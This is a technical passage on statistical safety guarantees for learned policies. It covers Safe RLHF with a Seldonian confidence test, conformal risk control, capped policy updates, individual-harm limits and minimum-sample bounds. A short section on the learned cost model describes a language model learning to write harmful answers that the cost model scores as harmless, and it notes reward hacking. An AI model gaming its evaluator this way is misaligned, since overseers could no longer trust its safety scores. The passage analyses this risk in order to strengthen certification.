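Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Safe RLHF uses one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. Chittepu and colleagues add a Seldonian safety test to this earlier method and call the result High-Confidence Safe RLHF.

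Both scoring models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. For the cost model, people marked which answer was more harmful. If $C(x,y)$ is the cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the training assumes that people call $y^+$ more harmful than $y^-$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-))}}.$$

The reward model learns in the same way from separate labels for helpfulness.

The language model is then trained to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model, subject to the constraint

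$$\hat{C} + K S \le C_{\max}, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_m}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $\hat C$ and $S$ are the average and standard deviation of the costs, $B$ is the number of answers in a training step, $m$ is the number of test prompts, and $t_B$ and $t_m$ are the factors from Student's t for the chosen δ. The multipliers 4 and 2, which the researchers found by experiment, widen the margin to allow for the many versions of the model that training compares on the same data.

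Finally, the trained model has to pass a t-test on the cost model's scores for its answers to held-out prompts.

The training constraint is much stricter than the test. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the test adds a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. If $B$ is the 128 answers that the researchers' four processors handled in each step, $K$ is about 0.50, so the training margin is half a standard deviation, 25 times the test's. A candidate that meets the training constraint will almost never fail the test, even with 200 test prompts, because half a standard deviation is then about seven standard errors. The guarantee therefore lowers performance mainly by making the candidate overcautious, and hardly at all through fallbacks.

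### Thirty trials and a hundred prompts

To check the error rate, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times on resampled data sets of 1,000 prompts, with a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test and was safe on a large held-out set. If the 30 trials were independent, zero failures would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, barely under the permitted 10%. The evidence is weaker than that because the trials resampled the same data. The same bound applies to the fallback rate, since no run fell back. If the candidates were as far inside the limit as the training intended, they would have been safe without the test, so the experiment reveals little about the test itself.

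A second experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B at five cost limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where a lower cost is safer. Safe RLHF met only the first three limits, while the new method met all five. Safe RLHF aims for the limit itself, so it should exceed a hard-to-meet limit about half the time. But each method had only one trial per limit, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. The paper also reports whether each model was safe but not its reward. The rewards at the five limits would have shown how much reward is lost per unit of extra strictness, which is the multiplier λ.

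The researchers then had another language model compare the two methods' answers to 100 unseen prompts. The judge was GPT-4 according to the main text, but the smaller GPT-4o mini according to the appendix.

| Model and criterion | New method preferred | Tie | Safe RLHF preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
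| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The leads in helpfulness are about three standard errors, and those in harmlessness are about two. These standard errors account only for the choice of prompts, so training both models again could change the result.

The method with the stricter constraint gave the more helpful answers, which is odd because, all else equal, a stricter constraint cannot raise the highest achievable reward. The paper describes its training algorithm, which compares two answers to each prompt, only for the new method, so part of the gain may come from the optimiser.

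The experiments therefore don't measure how much reward is lost by requiring higher confidence. To measure that, the researchers would have to vary δ, keep the optimiser the same and report the reward. The formula suggests that the effect could be noticeable. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise $K$ from 0.50 to about 0.91, so the training target would have to be almost twice as far inside the limit.

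A fallback would have reduced helpfulness on most prompts in this setting. The judge found the new Llama model more helpful than the model before RLHF on 87 of the 100 prompts and less helpful on 11.

### The certificate covers a score

The guarantee limits the average output of the learned cost model, which differs from actual harm in several ways.

The first problem is that a cost limit of 0 has no fixed meaning. The formula for the training probabilities contains only the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the human labels equally well. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

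Very harmless answers can also offset harmful ones. If 80% of answers have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of 15, the average is −1, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the harmful answers are far above it. In the reported experiments, the cost model classed only about 1% to 3% of the new method's answers as harmful.

The most serious problem is that the same cost model guides training and scores the test. If the language model learns to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, testing on held-out prompts won't reveal it. More prompts only make the user more confident in the wrong number, as with the learned environment models that all shared an error. Chittepu and colleagues describe the corresponding problem with rewards, where training raises the score while the answers get worse.

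People can check a sample of the answers instead. If they find no harmful answers among 230, the exact binomial bound certifies a harm rate of at most 1% at δ = 0.1. This bound also avoids the normal approximation behind the t-test. The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, but that requires costs with a known range, which a learned score doesn't have.

The usual assumption that future cases resemble the test cases is also less likely to hold for a public chatbot than for most of the policies discussed so far, because users who want harmful answers can rephrase their requests until the model gives one.

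### Limiting the average risk

Some methods recover reward by giving a weaker guarantee, that the expected loss is at most the safety limit α. This expectation averages over both future cases and the calibration data (the records used to choose a setting). The methods set no separate failure probability δ, so they don't guarantee that any particular released policy respects the limit.

Conformal risk control, published by Angelopoulos and other researchers in 2024, is the standard method of this kind. The user has a setting that makes the system more or less cautious, and $n$ calibration cases with losses between 0 and $B$. The method picks the most aggressive setting for which

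$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_n + B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of case $i$ at that setting. The extra $B$ treats the next case as if it will have the worst possible loss, and this is the whole margin of error. The guarantee requires the next case to come from the same source as the others, and the loss in each case must never increase when the setting becomes more cautious.

In the running example, suppose all settings are tested on the same 1,000 cases, and a case with a violation at one setting also has one at every more aggressive setting. The table compares conformal risk control with testing the settings in a fixed order at δ = 0.05. As before, the rewards are calculated assuming that estimates equal the true values.

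| Method | Violations allowed | Reward | Chance of releasing a policy over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 41 | 0.563 | 1 in 2 million |
| Exact binomial | 65 | 0.635 | 4.2% |
| Average risk | 79 | 0.677 | 48% |

With the average-risk guarantee, the user keeps 98% of the available improvement instead of 75%, but the released policy's true violation rate exceeds the 8% limit in almost half of all data sets. The guarantee still holds because the rate averages 7.99% over many data sets. In about one data set in twenty, the rate is at least 9.4%.

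More data reduces both the risk and the benefit of choosing this guarantee. With 10,000 cases, the overshoot in one data set out of twenty falls to about 0.45 percentage points, and the reward advantage over the exact binomial test falls from 0.042 to about 0.013.

For rare harms, the weaker guarantee on average risk requires about a third as much data as a high-confidence guarantee. The tumour classifier with a limit of 0.1% would need 999 test cases without a miss, compared with about 3,000 for 95% confidence. But a classifier with a miss rate just over the limit would have no misses in 999 cases 37% of the time.

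A guarantee on average risk and a high-confidence certificate each imply only a weak version of the other. If the average risk is at most α, Markov's inequality shows only that the released policy's risk exceeds 2α with probability at most 50%. To get 95% confidence that the risk is within a given limit this way, the user would have to set α to one-twentieth of that limit. Conversely, a 95% certificate for a limit of 0.08 allows an average risk of up to 0.126, because the risk could be as high as 1 in the 5% of cases where the certificate fails.

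A guarantee on average risk over data sets suits an organisation that calibrates many separate policies and cares about the total harm. It is much less suitable for a hospital with a single dosing rule, because the rule is calibrated on one data set and applied to every patient. If that data set is misleading, the error doesn't average out across patients.

### Capping the departure from the baseline

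Standard conformal risk control adjusts a setting that changes the loss in each case, such as how readily a program labels an image. Prinster and colleagues adapted it to adjust the policy itself. Their method, Conformal Policy Control, starts with a safe baseline $\pi_0$ and an untested candidate $\pi$, and caps how much more likely an action may become:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

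The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A very small cap β gives the baseline, and a very large one gives the candidate.

The method finds the cap as follows:

1. It starts with the smallest β and gives each record an importance weight for the capped policy.
2. It adds an imaginary record that has the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
3. It calculates the weighted average loss and moves to the next larger β if the average is at most α.
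4. It stops at the first β that fails and uses the last one that passed.

In the website example from the section on importance weights, the baseline shows advertisement A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%, and the candidate reverses the shares. Suppose that 1,000 recorded visitors made 8 complaints about A and 10 about B, and that the limit on the complaint rate is 3%. If the resulting complaint rates of 1% for A and 5% for B were exact, the site could show B to 50% of visitors. The imaginary complaint lowers this share to 45%, which corresponds to a cap of about 0.8. A pass-or-fail test would have rejected the candidate, because its estimated complaint rate is 4.2%, and kept B at 20%.

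To use the capped policy, a program draws an action from the candidate and keeps it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi)$; otherwise, it draws again. This works even when there are too many possible actions to list, as with text. It also lets the user change α without retraining, although a low cap may require many draws. The user must know the action probabilities of both policies, and the baseline's average risk must be within α.

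Raising the cap doesn't always increase the risk, so the usual proof of conformal risk control fails. Prinster and colleagues instead prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

The stability term ε bounds the expected relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record is replaced. For losses between 0 and 1, a risk limit of 0.08 and ε = 0.01, average risk is guaranteed to be at most 0.089. With a risk limit of 0.001, the same ε would give a bound of 0.011, eleven times the limit. The guarantee can therefore be weak for rare harms, where the cap often depends on very few records. On the website, one fewer complaint about B would raise the cap from about 0.8 to 1.0.

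The theorem also assumes exact weights. Exact weights are too slow to compute when several earlier policies collected the data, so the researchers treat these policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample. The proof therefore covers the version people would use in practice only approximately.

### A comparison on medical answers

Prinster and colleagues compared average-risk control with a high-confidence method on medical question answering. They used a related method, generalised conformal risk control, which adjusts a threshold rather than a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 medical questions. Another model split each answer into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked them against reference answers. The system deleted every claim whose confidence score fell below a threshold, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false.

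A stricter threshold can increase this loss. If an answer contains a true claim with a score of 0.5 and a false one with a score of 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 removes the true claim and raises the false share from 50% to 100%. The generalised method therefore starts at the strictest threshold, loosens it gradually, and stops before the first one that fails.

Over 25 random splits of the data and limits from 0.5% to 10%, the average-risk method kept the average false share at or below the limit. It retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, the high-confidence method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, and often many more. Much of this advantage comes from its smaller margin, which is roughly 0.0003 with about 3,400 calibration questions. Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.1 would be 0.018, nearly all of a 2% limit, although Learn then Test used a tighter bound here.

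This comparison comes closer than the RLHF study to measuring how much performance is lost by requiring high confidence, because both methods filter the same answers with the same scores. But the gap between them depends on the bound used, and a tighter bound would narrow it without weakening the guarantee. The theorem for the generalised method also requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, whereas the share of false claims jumps whenever the filter removes a claim, so the evidence that the method controls the risk here comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

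### When a constraint raises performance

In three other experiments, Prinster and colleagues found that limiting the risk sometimes improved the result. In one, a small language model worked on a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. It proposed sequences of 32 symbols and learned from their scores over several rounds, but many sequences were infeasible and earned nothing. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. When the limit on that share was set above 60%, the model did slightly better than it did without control.

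The likely reason is that infeasible proposals waste evaluations. If 80% of proposals are infeasible, 1,000 evaluations produce 200 useful scores, and if 60% are, they produce 400. The extra information can make up for less ambitious proposals. But a limit that allows more than half of all actions to fail is far too loose for patients, and the paper doesn't claim the same benefit for strict limits.

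The second experiment involved choosing which records to label for a prediction model, with a 20% limit on infeasible records. On some of the three data sets, choosing with this limit led to a lower prediction error than choosing without it. In the third experiment, a standard optimiser searched for the highest point of a two-dimensional function. It exceeded the 40% limit on infeasible points at all three settings, while the capped version stayed below it and earned a similar or slightly higher reward.

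These results are consistent with the rule that a constraint can only lower the best achievable reward, because that rule assumes the true reward of every policy is known. When a learner has little data, as in the simulations of Jia and colleagues, a constraint can help by preventing some choices based on overestimated rewards. The fair comparison is then with an ordinary learner that is also cautious, because a simple penalty for leaving the baseline might give the same benefit without a certificate.

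### Limiting harm to individuals

A policy can respect a limit on average cost and still harm many people. If a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, treating everyone improves the average. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) limits the probability that a new person receives the treatment and does worse than they would have without it. If the limit is $\alpha$ and the policy is used on $m$ people, the expected number harmed is at most $m\alpha$. Like the other conformal guarantees, this one holds on average over data sets.

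For each person, the method tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm them. It calculates a p-value by comparing the person's score with the scores of people in an earlier trial. A small p-value means strong evidence against harm, and the method gives the treatment only if the p-value is at most α.

No record can show that a person was harmed, because nobody is both treated and untreated. When outcomes are either good or bad, harm means a bad outcome with the treatment and a good one without it. A treated person who did well was therefore not harmed, and neither was an untreated person who did badly, but anyone else might have been. Jin and Egami use observable stand-ins for harm, and choose the calibration records according to whether the treated or the untreated group gives the sharper stand-in.

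In randomised trials, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the models used for the scores are wrong. In observational studies, the user has to estimate how likely each person was to get the treatment, and the guarantee is only asymptotic.

The limit covers the whole population, including people who aren't treated. Jin and Egami point out that treating people at random with probability α would satisfy the limit. If α is 5% and the policy treats one person in ten, up to half of those treated could be harmed. The share of people treated therefore matters when judging such a certificate, just as the fallback rate matters when judging a high-confidence test.

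Some of the lost benefit doesn't depend on the sample size. Suppose that 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients do well, and nothing in the records distinguishes the patients. The treatment may have harmed nobody, or it may have harmed 30% and helped 40%. A trial with a million patients wouldn't narrow that range, so with a limit of 5% on harm, the method has to withhold the treatment from most patients even if the treatment is harmless.

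## What tighter bounds recover and what only more data can

In the running example with 1,000 test episodes and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality loses 0.117 of reward compared with perfect knowledge, and the exact binomial test loses 0.045. Switching to the binomial test therefore recovers more than 60% of the loss without more test episodes. No inequality can recover much of the remaining 0.045, because the exact binomial test already passes safe candidates about as often as any valid test of 1,000 yes-or-no results can.

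### The least data any test needs

A test has to tell two cases apart. In the safe case, the candidate's violation rate is $p$, below the limit, and the user wants it to pass with probability at least β. In the limit case, the rate is $q$, right at the limit, and the candidate may pass with probability at most δ. If the two cases produce similar data, no test can treat them very differently. In numbers, every valid test of $n$ independent episodes satisfies

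$$n\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right] \;\ge\; \beta\ln\frac{\beta}{\delta}+(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\delta}.$$

The bracket on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two cases, which measures the average evidence in one episode. The candidate $a = 0.3$ has $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.08$. An episode without a violation is 1.033 times as likely in the safe case as in the limit case, and an episode with a violation is 0.625 times as likely. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios over the safe candidate's episodes gives $0.95\times 0.0321 - 0.05\times 0.4700 = 0.00698$. Because the episodes are independent, $n$ of them contain $n$ times as much evidence.

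The right-hand side is the binary divergence, which applies the same formula to the two possible decisions, pass and fail. It measures how much the test's pass rate must differ between the two cases. For a 90% pass rate and δ = 0.05, it is 2.376. The inequality holds because the test's decision depends only on the data, so the decision can't separate the cases better than the data do.

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proved a more general version for several data sources and for tests that may stop early. *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (2016) states the version for a single source, which replaces $n$ with the expected number of episodes in the safe case. In the running example, the minimum is 2.376/0.00698, or 341 episodes.

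The table gives the number of episodes that $a = 0.3$ needs for a 90% chance of passing, to two significant figures in the middle columns.

| Error probability δ | Hoeffding | Exact binomial | Minimum for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,500 | 590 | 341 |
| 0.01 | 3,600 | 900 | 548 |
| 0.001 | 5,100 | 1,300 | 844 |
| 0.000001 | 9,400 | 2,500 | 1,734 |

The exact test reduces the data required by a factor of about four in every row. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) gives bounds that explain why. For yes-or-no outcomes, the divergence lies between $2(q-p)^2$ and $(q-p)^2/(q(1-q))$, or between 0.0018 and 0.0122 here. Hoeffding's inequality in effect uses the lower value, but the true divergence is 3.9 times as large.

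Good bounds have little slack in other settings too. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, the certified safety levels were close to those measured on ten million trajectories per environment, although the certificates used far fewer trajectories. The two were closest for very safe policies.

### Stopping early

The gap between 590 and 341 episodes comes from fixing the number of episodes in advance. The exact test has to run all 590, even when the answer is clear early on. Wald's sequential test of 1945 updates the evidence after every episode and can stop early. In the running example, it releases the candidate once the record is about 18 times as likely at a 5% violation rate as at 8%, and stops without releasing it once the record is about 9.5 times as likely at 8% as at 5%. If the true rate is 5%, it needs about 341 episodes on average. The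 average is highest, between 400 and 500, when the true rate is about 6.4%, and a single run can take more than 590 episodes.

The saving depends on a good guess of the candidate's rate. Kaufmann and colleagues recall that Wald's test can need only a quarter as many samples as a fixed-size test when the data are normally distributed and both hypotheses are fully specified. They show that this advantage disappears for small δ when the test compares two normal distributions with unknown means.

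*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test that needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods to compare the success rates of two robot policies. Such savings matter in robotics, where a comparison often has only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). With 60 trials and a limit of 8%, the exact test allows one violation, and a candidate with a true violation rate of 5% passes only 19% of the time. Early stopping can't help much with so few trials, since 60 is far below the minimum of 341 trials.

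### Getting more evidence from each episode

The minimum of 341 applies when the user learns only whether a violation occurred in each episode. A user who can partly predict the result beforehand can go below it.

Control variates can use a simulator that predicts the cost of each real episode. The user subtracts a multiple of this prediction from the real cost, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard situations, then adds back the same multiple of the simulator's average prediction over many more situations. The simulator's errors cancel on average, so it doesn't have to be accurate, but its predictions must rise and fall with the real costs.

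Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance for $n$ real episodes, each paired with a simulation, and $k$ further simulations:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real costs and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated costs. With unlimited simulation, the user saves a share $\rho^2$ of the real episodes. Halving the number takes a correlation of 0.71, and saving 90% takes 0.95. In the running example, a correlation of 0.71 would reduce the exact test's 590 episodes to roughly 300 under the normal approximation. Such a correlation is hard to reach for rare harms, because the simulator has to predict which episodes will contain one.

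A certificate also needs a valid margin, which uses up part of the saving. For a robot arm picking up many kinds of objects, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 real trials with up to 700 extra simulations and calculated a guaranteed interval with a betting method. The correlation averaged 0.72, and the interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved just over 25% of the real trials. The formula above predicts a 48% lower variance for these numbers. The difference probably comes from the stricter interval and from subtracting the whole prediction instead of the best multiple of it.

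A second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, saved just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved nothing. A user should therefore measure the correlation on a small set of paired trials before running thousands of simulations.

Badithela and colleagues also warn against the simpler intervals that are common with control variates. These intervals use a variance estimated from the paired trials, and the estimate can be too low when there are few trials. In a test that used one simulator in place of reality, such intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulations grew.

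Doubly robust estimates use the same idea with a value function learned from old records, so they need no simulator. *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested them on five simulated robots, where they needed 439 to 658 episodes to match the accuracy of a plain average over 1,000 episodes run with the candidate. The saving would probably be smaller when certification requires a guaranteed bound, as it was for the robot arm.

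### Choosing which policy collects the data

Episodes run with the candidate contain far more evidence about it than baseline episodes do, as the advertising study showed, but it can be more efficient to try actions with uncertain results more often and correct for this with importance weights. Cook and colleagues studied a trial design that assigns patients to treatment or control in proportion to the standard deviation of each group's outcomes. If this is 0.4 with the treatment and 0.1 without it, 80% of patients should get the treatment, and the trial needs about 26% fewer patients than one with equal groups. On the five simulated robots, combining a tailored data-collecting policy with doubly robust estimates reduced the number of episodes from 1,000 to between 225 and 492.

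The same data can be used to evaluate several candidate policies. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, on three of these robots, its shared data collection reduced variance to about 11% of the level under ordinary on-policy evaluation.

A policy that seeks out uncertain results may also cause more harm. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) found that an earlier method of this kind had about 1.6 times the candidate policy's cost per episode in a grid world. They therefore looked for the lowest-variance policy whose cost was no higher than the candidate's. That policy's cost per episode was about 15% lower than the candidate's, and on the five robots it reached the same accuracy with 25% to 58% less total cost.

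This constraint protects patients or customers only as well as a trial of the candidate policy would, so if the candidate is unsafe, the data-collecting policy may be too. Chen and colleagues mention a fixed cost limit as an alternative but warn that sometimes no policy can meet it. Both methods also learn the data-collecting policy from old records, and their developers recommend running the candidate policy instead when there are too few records.

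### Releasing in stages

A user who may only run certified policies can move to an ambitious candidate in steps. Suppose the earlier baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the candidate chooses them with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Testing the candidate on 2,000 baseline episodes is only as informative as testing it on about 103 episodes of its own. The user can instead run the baseline for 1,000 episodes and use them to test a 60/40 policy, for which they are as informative as 456 of that policy's own episodes. If the 60/40 policy passes, the user runs it for the other 1,000 episodes, which are as informative as 442 of the 70/30 policy's own episodes for testing that policy.

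Each stage needs its own share of δ, and the intermediate policy also has to pass, so it should itself be a clear improvement.

*InvEvolve* (2026) proves a guarantee for this kind of schedule in inventory control, where a language model helps generate the rules. Under its assumptions, there is a high probability that every period's policy is no worse than the reference baseline.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) covers environments that react to the policy, as pedestrians react to a car. After deploying each policy, the method collects new runs, measures how far the environment departed from the method's predictions, and adds a safety margin that grows with the size of the next policy change. For a 10% failure rate and δ = 0.05, the algorithm's formula requires at least 150 runs at each stage.

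The clearest measured evidence that collecting data in stages helps is still the Mountain Car experiment by Thomas and colleagues, where episodes collected in rounds led to higher returns than a single batch of the same size.

### Moving the candidate away from the limit

Proposing a safer candidate is often the easiest way to reduce the minimum amount of data, because that amount is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the candidate's distance from the limit. The table shows the minimum for a 90% pass rate at δ = 0.05.

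| Setting $a$ | Violation rate | Return | Minimum episodes for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.53 | 109 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.56 | 181 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.59 | 341 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.62 | 805 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.65 | 3,362 |

Each step up adds 0.03 to the return, but the last one requires more than 2,500 extra episodes. Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on how long the policy will be in use. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day would quickly make up for the extra episodes, while a clinic with a few hundred patients a year probably never would.

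### What no sample size repairs

A certificate applies only to the population sampled in the test data. Suppose the candidate has a violation rate of 5%, but a fifth of future patients belong to a new group with a rate of 25%. The overall rate rises to 9%, above the limit, and a million test episodes from the old population would not have revealed the increase. Waudby-Smith and colleagues constructed confidence sequences that remain valid while the environment drifts, but these track average performance so far and don't predict next month's performance.

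The certified bound shows how much change the user can tolerate. If the bound is 6.5% and the limit is 8%, the policy stays within the limit as long as no more than 1.6% of future episodes come from a different population, even if all of those episodes contain a violation.

A wrong cost measure causes the same problem. If 40% of violations go unrecorded, a recorded rate of 5% means a true rate of 8.3%, however many episodes there are. Haroon and Fleming point out that benchmarks supply the cost function, which is the hard part to write down in practice. A user can detect missing violations by having people check a random sample of episodes independently of the records.

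Even with more baseline episodes, the user can't learn the results of actions that the baseline never takes. To certify a candidate that takes those actions, the user needs a small trial, some randomness in the baseline, or an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

### An order for the remedies

It makes sense to begin with whatever costs no new episodes:

1. Check the cost measure, the population and the baseline's coverage of the candidate's actions. A fault in any of them makes the rest pointless.
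2. Replace a loose inequality with the exact binomial bound or, for graded costs, Gaffke's.
3. Cut the number of candidates, or test them in a fixed order, so that δ isn't divided more than necessary.
4. Calculate the minimum number of episodes for the candidate. If the available data fall short of it, choose a safer candidate or plan to collect more.
5. Try a simulator or a model learned from old records on a few dozen paired episodes, and use it only if the correlation is high enough to pay for itself.
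6. Collect more data, preferably with the candidate or a certified policy close to it, and with a sequential test if episodes are expensive.

As with the choice of inequality, the user has to settle all of this before the final test.

### What a certificate should report

A reader can judge a certificate from six numbers, which the table gives for $a = 0.3$ after 50 violations in 1,000 test episodes.

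| Figure | Running example |
|---|---|
| Error probability δ | 0.05 |
| Number of test episodes $n$ | 1,000, all run with the candidate |
| Bound | violation rate at most 6.3% by the exact binomial test; limit 8% |
| Number of tests | 1, counting failures and earlier looks |
| Predicted fallback rate | 18%, calculated from the search data before the test |
| Reward forgone | about 0.09 |

Reporting the bound is more useful than reporting only "passed", because a reader with a stricter limit of 7% can see that the policy meets it too. If the episodes came from the baseline, the certificate should also give the effective sample size. The reported number of tests must include every test that shared the same δ. Haroon and Fleming, for example, state that their guarantee holds for each run separately and that they make no joint claim across tasks. If the predicted probability of release is right,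 the share of releases that are wrong is at most about 6%, which is δ divided by that probability (0.05/0.82).

Developers are least likely to report the reward forgone, because nobody knows the best safe policy. They can estimate it as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier times the gap between the candidate's estimated cost and the limit, which here gives 3 × 0.03 = 0.09. After a fallback, the figure would be 0.18, the whole available improvement. The user can compare the reward forgone with the expense of more test episodes to decide whether to continue testing or accept the result.
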